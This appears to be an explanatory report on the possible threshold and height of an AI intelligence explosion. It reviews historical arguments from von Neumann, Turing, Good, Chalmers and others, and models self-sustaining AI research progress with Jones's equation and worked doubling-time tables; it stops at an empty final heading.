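# The unknown threshold and unknown height of an intelligence explosion

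## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is unknown about it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months or less. Nobody knows its threshold or its height. The threshold is the point at which AI helps AI research enough for progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. The height is how far capability would then climb before something stopped it.

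I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Later writers have disputed this inference. Good (1962) had already described the same step, imagining bringing a machine up to the level of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one.

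### The feedback loop

AI systems do part of AI research, including writing code, running experiments and proposing changes to how models learn. Some of those changes succeed, making the next model more capable, or equally capable and cheaper to train or run. Its developer uses it for the same research, where it does tasks that its predecessor could not, or runs in more copies on the same chips. More research gets done, and another round begins. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "generation time" for the length of one round, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

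The usual term for the whole process is recursive self-improvement. The term applies even when no single machine rewrites itself. Ord uses it for everything from human researchers with a little AI help to AI systems that do all the work, and he includes gains that soon taper off.

Because AI systems can be copied, the loop could be much stronger than ordinary progress, in which better tools help build better tools. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how much research labour one company's chips could supply if AI systems as good as human experts cost about as much to run as today's models. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a day. A model produces roughly 500,000 tokens doing research that would take a human an eight-hour day. At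 that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands.

In late 2026, this loop is already running, with people still involved. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made as much progress in one year as they would have made in about two years at the earlier pace, mostly because of AI help with coding. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted its most useful evidence.

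### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can improve AI by more than one route. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and code.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and each chip gets better.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and the number of chips grows.

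The software loop is the fastest because it requires no manufacturing. Training a leading model takes about three months, fine-tuning an existing one takes much less, and the improved model can start on research almost at once. Chips are slower. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but the design matters little until many copies exist. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues infer that matching the existing stock with new chips would take about a year. Building a new factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over software research before the other two kinds of work, since it is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on how their staff do it.

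A fast loop may still be weak. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions. Ord expects the gains from such rewriting to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Davidson and colleagues thought the slowest loop, chip production, was the most likely to accelerate by itself. In March 2025 they very roughly guessed its chance of doing so at 80%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 50% for software. One difference is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while doubling research may not double discoveries.

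Most recent literature concerns the software-driven explosion, which would run on a roughly fixed stock of chips, because this kind could come first and leave the least time to react.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Most researchers measure how far such a process has gone by starting with algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. Suppose a company trains a model with 1,000 units of computing power and later finds methods that give the same result with 10. Its algorithmic efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If it also has ten times as many chips, it now has 10,000 units of computing power, which can do what would have taken 1,000,000 units with the old methods.

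That last figure is the company's effective compute, which is its computing power multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. It has grown a thousandfold, or by three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips would hardly change, so the whole thousandfold gain would have to come from better methods.

Gains of this size have happened, but they took years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700, or almost three orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026. Davidson and colleagues equate three orders of magnitude of effective compute with a jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

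Effective compute is a convenient but imperfect measure, because it does not distinguish between doing the same thing with less compute and doing something new. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if only the total amount of research labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same doubt applies to the 20 million automated researchers above. Ord goes further and says that a model in which only efficiency grows describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion.

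### Competing definitions

Writers disagree about what counts as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less", which depends on how fast progress is relative to recent years. Cunningham and colleagues focus instead on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. This depends on whether the growth rate rises as AI improves, regardless of the absolute speed. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

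The same events can meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose AI replaces human researchers and progress becomes ten times as fast, then stays at that pace, so that each year brings what used to be a decade of progress. Davidson and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli would not, because he requires the growth rate to keep rising and deliberately excludes a temporary rise. Chan and colleagues' wording seems to fit this case, but they add in a note that a software-driven explosion in their sense needs self-sustaining acceleration.

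Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months and each later one takes 1% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 100 years, so mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after a century. But progress is not ten times as fast as at the start until year 90. For the first few decades, the acceleration would be self-sustaining but far too slow to fit years of progress into months.

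Ord gives an opposite case, in which some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. After a year it has risen about 300-fold and is still accelerating, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. Ord argues more generally that each round of the loop takes some time and adds a finite amount. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the process would need infinitely many rounds before then, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero. The time that training runs and chip factories take makes this very unlikely. In Tadepalli's equations, growth does reach infinity in finite time exactly when acceleration is self-sustaining, but the equations treat improvement as continuous, with no minimum time for a round.

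Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. If a model predicts an infinite value at some time, it must stop describing the world accurately before then. Even a measure that did become infinite might mean little. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between failures is infinite, but its accuracy is only 100%.

These differences matter when people quote forecasts. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts used another definition, in which technological progress in general becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of respondents thought this at least as likely as not. Their answer is weak evidence about whether AI progress alone would accelerate, and no evidence about whether progress would become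 infinite. Below, "intelligence explosion" has its everyday meaning of years of AI progress in months or less.

### Threshold and height

An explosion in that sense could begin soon or late, and it could be small or large. Davidson and colleagues describe scenarios that fit three of the four combinations below, and they find all of these scenarios fairly plausible. The example for the fourth, an explosion that starts late and soon stops, is invented.

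| | Soon stops | Goes far |
|---|---|---|
| **Early start** | AI takes over software research within a few years. Effective compute rises by about three orders of magnitude in a rush, and then software gains dry up. | The same beginning, but software gains continue for six orders of magnitude or more and speed up chip design and production in turn. |
| **Late start** | Software and chip design do not feed back strongly enough. Acceleration waits for robots that build chip factories, and a shortage of energy soon ends it. | Acceleration again waits for automated factories and begins slowly, but there is so much room for growth that it eventually becomes extremely fast. |

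If we knew for certain that the threshold was two years away, we would know which row of the table we were in, but not which column. In the upper left cell, AI improves by about one GPT-sized jump, and then progress pauses. In the upper right cell, AI improves by at least two such jumps from software alone, and faster hardware progress follows.

A simple equation of Ord's shows why the start of an intelligence explosion reveals so little about its end. Capability, *A*, grows at the rate *f(A) − g(A)*, where *f* is the push from the feedback loop and *g* is a drag that is tiny at first and grows with *A*. Capability stops rising at the level where the drag equals the push, which is the ceiling. The threshold depends on how strong the push is near today's capability, while the ceiling depends on where the two curves meet, at levels no one has observed.

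In the most familiar example, logistic growth, the rate is *kA − kA²/K*, where *k* is a constant and *K* is the ceiling. At *A* = 1, the growth rates of a world with a ceiling of 1,000 and a world with a ceiling of 1,000,000 differ by a tenth of one percent, which is far too small a difference for any measurement of AI progress to detect.

The drag can also come from processes that AI is not good at improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose running cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If the two start out costing the same and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress on the improvable process could look explosive while it lasted, and Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

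A high ceiling also does not imply a low threshold, because a technology can be very far from its limits and still not improve fast enough to drive its own acceleration. Computer chips have had enormous room for improvement and have improved a great deal, but keeping up the pace took ever more researchers. Chan and colleagues note the same pattern in agriculture and drug development.

The distance to the ceiling affects an explosion's top speed as well as its height. Davidson and colleagues point out that the longer progress accelerates, the faster it can become, so an explosion with more room to grow would also be more abrupt at its peak.

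## What level of ability has been thought enough to start one?

Since the 1940s, mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed levels of ability that would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. These range from assembling machine parts to doing all of AI research, and most of the proposals rest on analogy or informal argument.

### Critical size in machines and minds

The mathematician John von Neumann made one of the earliest proposals in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He observed that living things have had descendants far more complicated than themselves, which seems to conflict with how machines work. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain both a description of the product and instructions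 for building it, so complexity ought to fall from maker to product.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

He used "complexity" to mean the potential to do difficult things. He did not know how to measure this, so he counted parts as a crude substitute, using one or two dozen simple kinds such as switches, girders and artificial muscles. He guessed that the critical number was in the millions, but he had no good estimate and warned that the number depends on how one defines a part. Counting parts has turned out to be a poor guide, because their arrangement matters much more than their number. A modern processor, for example, has billions of transistors but does not build anything by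 itself.

*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) proves that such a threshold exists in a formal model. Each entity has a "generation rank", and those below a certain rank have descendants of ever lower rank. Only entities at or above that rank can avoid this decline, but they can do so without improving fast enough for an explosion. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for natural selection, rather than for self-copying, which even crystals can do. Life on Earth passed that point and then took billions of years to produce humans.

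Alan Turing proposed a threshold for minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), where he compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea presented to them gives rise to less than one further idea on average, though in a few minds one idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical but left the question open, and he said that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

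A mind that is supercritical in Turing's sense produces more ideas, but not necessarily better minds. People have had such minds for thousands of years, but they could not use their theories to rebuild their own brains, so they did not start an intelligence explosion.

Real atomic piles show what a precise threshold requires. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first one to go critical, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction would sustain itself once each neutron led, on average, to more than one new neutron. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach this point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. He raised the average to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come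 out at once, the same average would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

Fermi could make this calculation because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for AI.

### Good's inference and its missing premise

I. J. Good set his threshold at two different heights. In Good (1959), a machine only had to be "good enough" for people to put it to work designing a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, it had to be ultraintelligent. The 1965 argument has these steps, of which Good left the third and fifth unstated:

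1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine can design better machines than any human can.
3. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can do the same in turn.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

One weakness is in step 4. Good compared the machine with any single person, but a large community may have designed it. A machine that beats each of them separately might still be a worse designer than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine could close this gap.

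The move from step 5 to step 6 has a bigger problem. Even if every machine can design a better one, each generation could take longer than the last. To get an explosion, Good also needed the premise that a better designer finds the next improvement at least as easy, relative to its ability, as its predecessor found the last one.

Suppose each machine is a 10% better designer than the one before, and the first such improvement takes twelve months. If each improvement requires 5% more work than the last, ability grows faster than difficulty, and the tenth improvement takes about eight months. If each requires 30% more work, the tenth takes four and a half years. Steps 1 to 5 hold in both cases, but improvement accelerates only in the first.

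Good made one guess about how hard improvement would be. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no evidence for this, and the guess covers only one step up from human level.

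### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply what Good had left out. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), he uses δ for the gap in intelligence between the first AI smarter than any human and its creator. If each system can create another at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough steps will lead to superintelligence, which he defines as being as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

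For this to work, design ability has to keep up with intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and lists ways in which it might fail:

- Intelligence may have an upper limit.
- Returns may diminish. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.
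- More intelligent systems may not be better designers.

The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose a score rises by ten points with every generation of machines. The steps are equal, as the argument requires, but the logarithm of the score rises by smaller and smaller steps. The argument therefore fails on the logarithmic scale, although the machines are the same. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent".

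He also weakens the thesis to make it easier to defend. It only has to hold for one kind of AI that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if each increase is much smaller than the last, intelligence will approach a limit. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) answers that Chalmers's definitions rule this out, because every step must be at least δ. That is correct, but McDermott can still object that the definitions do not explain why a system should be able to create a successor that is better by the full δ.

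David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. The proportionality thesis does seem to describe a condition that an intelligence explosion would need, with little evidence that the condition holds. Yudkowsky looks for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, but evolution is a very different process from AI research.

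Even if the thesis is true, it implies nothing about speed. When Chalmers writes that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI that surpasses humans, he means within decades. He thinks it could come sooner, partly because such systems would run on much faster hardware than human brains, but this is a separate assumption. A steady rise over thirty years would satisfy his argument but be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

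Chalmers argues that starting an intelligence explosion does not require general intelligence. The argument for an explosion works for any "self-amplifying" ability, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would also rise if they were correlated with programming ability. Whether they are is a factual question, and Chalmers expects the answer to differ between abilities.

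### From universal learners to a fast von Neumann

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall asks whether there is a level of ability from which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this level universality, by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory. Being able to build one's equal is not enough, because humans might create a human-level AI, which creates another human-level AI, and so on without any improvement.

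The evidence against universality was that nobody had seen it. Chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI, however long they work. AI programs meant to keep learning had all stopped making progress, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest. Hall thought the scientific community was the most convincing example in favor of universality. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the community as a whole has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions, and he saw no upper bound on what it could learn.

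This led him to suggest that the average human mind may be just below universality. He noted that research seems to require an IQ of about 140 and that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers, though he cautioned that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. An AI of average human intelligence, running a thousand times faster than a person, might just get a lot of work done. He thought unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists.

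Science's progress so far does not prove that it will never reach a limit. Universality is also about how far improvement can go, and a community that could improve without limit might still do so slowly. The need for a community looks easier to meet now than it did in 2007, given Chan and colleagues' estimate that one company's chips could supply the labour of about 20 million researchers. But Hall wanted a community because individuals get stuck in mistaken assumptions that others who think differently can get past, and 20 million copies of one model might all get stuck in the same assumptions.

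In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) puts the threshold at an AI smart enough to understand its own design and work out how to improve it. Being able to do any household job would not be enough. The explosion would start when a sufficiently able system "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory, and until then the speed of human thought would limit progress.

A system probably does not need to understand its own design. The engineer Igor Aleksander similarly claimed that humans would need complete self-knowledge to build something smarter than themselves. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligent systems by a different route from the human one, so their makers need no such knowledge. Natural selection is an even clearer case, since it produced humans without any understanding.

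Yudkowsky builds on the same fact to argue that Good's 1965 condition is much more than an explosion requires. Natural selection cannot write a computer science paper, yet it produced human intelligence by trial and error. This took an enormous number of trials, between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms by one simple estimate. Human engineers search far fewer designs but choose them much more cleverly. An AI could fall between the two. It could be less intelligent than a human computer scientist but try many more designs, and it could try fewer designs than evolution but search more efficiently. It could also use each improvement at once in its search for the next, whereas evolution did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan *Homo sapiens*.

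Yudkowsky tried to put bounds on the starting level. The lower bound is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, because running one repeatedly on itself does not lead to an explosion. The upper bound is an AI with von Neumann's ability that works faster than he did and pursues many more lines of research at once. If even this AI could not build something better than itself, humans could not either. Yudkowsky's median guess was "somewhere in the middle", which he said came mostly from ignorance.

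He also gives a serious argument for the upper part of his range. Mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice, and AI systems may similarly contribute little until they can do computer science. In that case, humans would have to do nearly all the work until AI was competitive with them.

Events since 2013 have raised the bottom of the range. AI systems that write most of the code at leading AI companies are far more capable than a compiler, and by late 2026 they had sped up progress without causing an explosion. These systems also contribute well before they can do the whole job, so the pure form of the mouse argument looks wrong.

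Yudkowsky considered what to infer from the absence of an explosion so far. Researchers keep building systems that combine intelligence and amount of search in new ways. None has set off an explosion, so the chance that the next one will is small, but the chance that one eventually will is much higher. He appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* trials a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) of happening on the next. After 98 new systems without an explosion, the rule gives a 1% chance that the next system will start one and a 50% chance that at least one of the next 99 will. The rule is a weak guide here because nobody knows what to count as one trial, and newer systems are much more capable than older ones.

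### Crossover and full automation

Two later proposals define the threshold by the work AI does rather than its intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's own actions contribute more to its improvement than the work others do on it. From then on, each improvement to the system strengthens the main source of further improvement.

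But Bostrom also defines the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Crossover concerns only the effort. If resistance grows faster than effort, progress will slow down even though most of the effort comes from the system itself, so the argument from crossover is missing the same premise as Good's.

It may also be hard to decide whether people or AI contribute more, because they need each other and their contributions can't be cleanly separated. METR estimates that Anthropic's models made two years of progress in one, mostly thanks to AI, which suggests that close to half of the progress would disappear without AI. Much more than half might disappear without the human researchers, who still direct the work.

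Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines the claim that the critical threshold is full automation of AI research. They call systems that could do this ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). Such systems could replace any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company.

This proposal is the most concrete, because companies know what their researchers do. It also comes with a reason to expect a large change, since the chips that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Eth and Davidson suggest that with this extra labour, algorithmic efficiency might double every one or two months instead of about every six.

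However, the first fully automated systems might be much less productive. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. A company could therefore have AI with the required ability but little more research labour than before. Eth and Davidson expect this thinking time to fall soon afterwards.

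Full automation would not guarantee an explosion. In one example, efficiency doubles in the first month, but each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Whether progress slows or accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Full automation may not be necessary for very fast progress. If AI did 90% of researchers' work in no time, and they spent all their time on the remaining tenth, they could work up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a year of progress would take about five weeks, even though people would still be doing essential work. The speedup would not be self-sustaining if the automated share stayed at 90%, but progress could keep accelerating for a while if that share kept rising.

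### Why there is no usable number

The proposed thresholds measure different things, so averaging them would not give a meaningful estimate. An AI could be excellent at computer science but poor at persuading people, and pass Yudkowsky's threshold but not Good's. A household robot might equal an average person in everyday tasks but be useless in a laboratory. Von Neumann's millions of parts and Hall's IQ of 140 are the most specific figures, but neither converts into a score on any test of AI.

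A single level of ability also makes less sense for AI than for people. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. Programming later became one of AI's strongest skills. Eth and Davidson reported in 2025 that AI could beat human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but that humans did better when both had longer. AI can't fully automate research until it is good enough at every necessary skill, but its strongest skills can speed up research years earlier.

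AI has taken over research work gradually, which blurs the threshold. There may be no obvious moment when human-driven progress gives way to AI-driven progress. Good expected a very short transition because he thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. In Loosemore's scenario, the AI likewise arrives at the laboratory on a particular day. Good would have welcomed a more gradual change, since he wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

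There has also been no intelligence explosion to calibrate an estimate against, so all the evidence comes from AI systems that did not start one. Those systems can show that a particular level of ability was not enough under particular conditions, but not how much more is needed. Fermi, by contrast, had a theory of neutrons and could check his calculations against measurements as the pile grew.

### Is human level special?

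Most of these proposals put the threshold near human ability. Human ability is a convenient reference point because humans are the only known designers of AI and their work can be compared with a machine's in many ways. But "human level" covers a wide range. Chalmers means at least the average human, Loosemore means someone able to compete with the best, and Good's 1965 condition requires more than any human's ability.

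The threshold could be lower than any of these. Chalmers points out that a system far below human intelligence would be enough if it could improve itself repeatedly, although he knows of no clear example except evolution, which he considers indirect. The threshold could also be higher. If Hall is right, matching an average person would not be enough. Even the first AI to equal human researchers might find further progress as hard as they do, and gain little from its extra speed.

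Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something we care about. That is a good reason to use human level as a landmark, but it does not show that anything changes at that level.

Once AI no longer needs people for any part of AI research, the supply of research labour depends on chips and algorithms rather than on how many people can do the work. This would happen when AI reaches human level in AI research, whatever its ability at everything else. It would remove one limit on the feedback loop, but it would not make the next improvement easier to find.

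## What makes the feedback loop self-sustaining?

AI progress can keep speeding up by itself only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than research gets harder. Good's argument leaves out this premise, though economists already had an equation for it. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explain that the equation matters because a forecast of AI capabilities depends on how strong the feedback is, not just on whether there is any.

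### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. For AI, let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. Then:

*dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises, and *c* is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which makes the exponents easier to understand:

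*growth rate = c × L^λ ÷ A^β*

- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they never do, and a fixed team keeps improving efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

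With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth in efficiency (*A*) slows. The growth rate can stay steady only if *L^λ* rises as fast as *A^β*, which happens when *A* doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research labour (*L*). The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is 2, each doubling of research labour supports two doublings of efficiency.

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical growth rates. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the usual reasoning that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns are high enough for an explosion once AI does the research. For example, if efficiency has doubled every year while research labour has doubled every two years, *r* is 2.

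### Letting AI supply the labour

For human researchers, *L* depends on hiring, training and, in the long run, population. Ord mentions a study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years, the human population and economy grew faster as the population got larger. Better technology supported more people, who invented more technology, but raising and educating people takes decades.

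If AI does all the research, this loop can run much faster. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 automated researchers. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run 2,000. So *L = k × A*, where *k* depends on the number of chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

*dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)*

*growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)*

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Since *r* is λ/β, acceleration requires *r* above 1.

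Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls *p*. *r* and *p* are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.25.

A toy model from Forethought gives the same condition without exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

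Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling then takes three papers and 1.5 months, so progress speeds up. Because the workforce doubles every time, progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles.

Deriving the threshold from Jones's equation requires research labour, *L*, to be proportional to *A*. This is reasonable if the improvements make AI cheaper to run. But if they make training more efficient, a company may use them to train a more capable model instead of running more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that *L* is still proportional to *A* in this case, but call the assumption potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, the feedback could be stronger than the equation implies.

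### A loop that speeds up and one that slows down

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 in an example. These values are averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research, and they give an *r* of about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to *A^0.39*, so it rises by 31% with every doubling of efficiency, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

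If *r* is instead 0.7, with λ at 1, β at about 1.43 and the same first doubling time, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes, *r* = 1.39 | Months since start, *r* = 1.39 | Months it takes, *r* = 0.7 | Months since start, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 18.7 |
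| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 29.7 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 44.4 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 48.5 | 175.5 |

After about 17 months, progress in the accelerating case is ten times as fast as at the start, and efficiency has risen several hundredfold. In the slowing case, efficiency has risen not quite eightfold by then, and nine doublings take more than 14 years. Because the equation has no ceiling, progress with an *r* below 1 keeps slowing but never stops.

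The accelerating case can't continue for long. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would take about 19 months in total, and efficiency would then be infinite. The third doubling would take less time than a typical three-month training run, and the twentieth would take less than a day. The equation must therefore stop holding before month 19, and probably well before. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

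The 17-month figure also depends on assumptions that don't affect whether *r* is above 1. The value of 1.40 for λ is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Ord's account of Jones's model, λ is at most 1. Whether *r* is above 1 depends on the ratio of the exponents, but the acceleration past that threshold depends on the difference between them. Halving both exponents would lower λ to 0.70 and leave *r* unchanged, but each doubling would then take 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold speedup would take about 32 months.

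The starting pace matters just as much. Chan and colleagues' example starts at roughly today's pace, but full automation could cause an immediate jump in research labour. If the first doubling took one month, which is the fast end of Forethought's guess, the tenfold speedup would take less than four months.

### Before AI does all the work

The condition that *r* exceeds 1 applies when AI supplies all the research labour. While people still do some of the work, doubling AI's efficiency does not double the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by *s*, the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if *r × s* is above 1.

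In the derivation above, *s* was exactly 1. With Chan and colleagues' value for *r*, the feedback loop would sustain itself if *s* exceeded 0.72, meaning that doubling efficiency added more than about 65% to the research effort. If *r* were 2, adding just over 41% would be enough. The loop could therefore become self-sustaining before full automation. But if *r* were 0.7, even full automation would not be enough, unless more capable AI systems added more to the research effort than the extra copies that the same efficiency gain could provide.

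The feedback loop requires better algorithms to make AI more capable and more capable AI to speed up research. The METR note describes the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model. This effect depends on how AI systems differ from human researchers and how much extra intelligence helps research, both of which Cunningham and colleagues think are poorly understood.

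Other loops can help too. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make AI better still. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the contributions of these loops add up, so several weak loops can together accelerate AI progress. If the software loop contributed 0.7 and the loops through revenue contributed 0.4, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate. But this would require a growing stock of chips, so it would not be a software-driven explosion.

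*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The infinity again means that the model stops working at some point, but the simulation shows how a little automation in other sectors could add to a strong software loop.

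The condition also covers only the abilities that feed back into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms, a task whose results are easy to check, but not at other valuable work. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate by itself while AI's usefulness elsewhere rose much more slowly.

### A reproduction number for AI research

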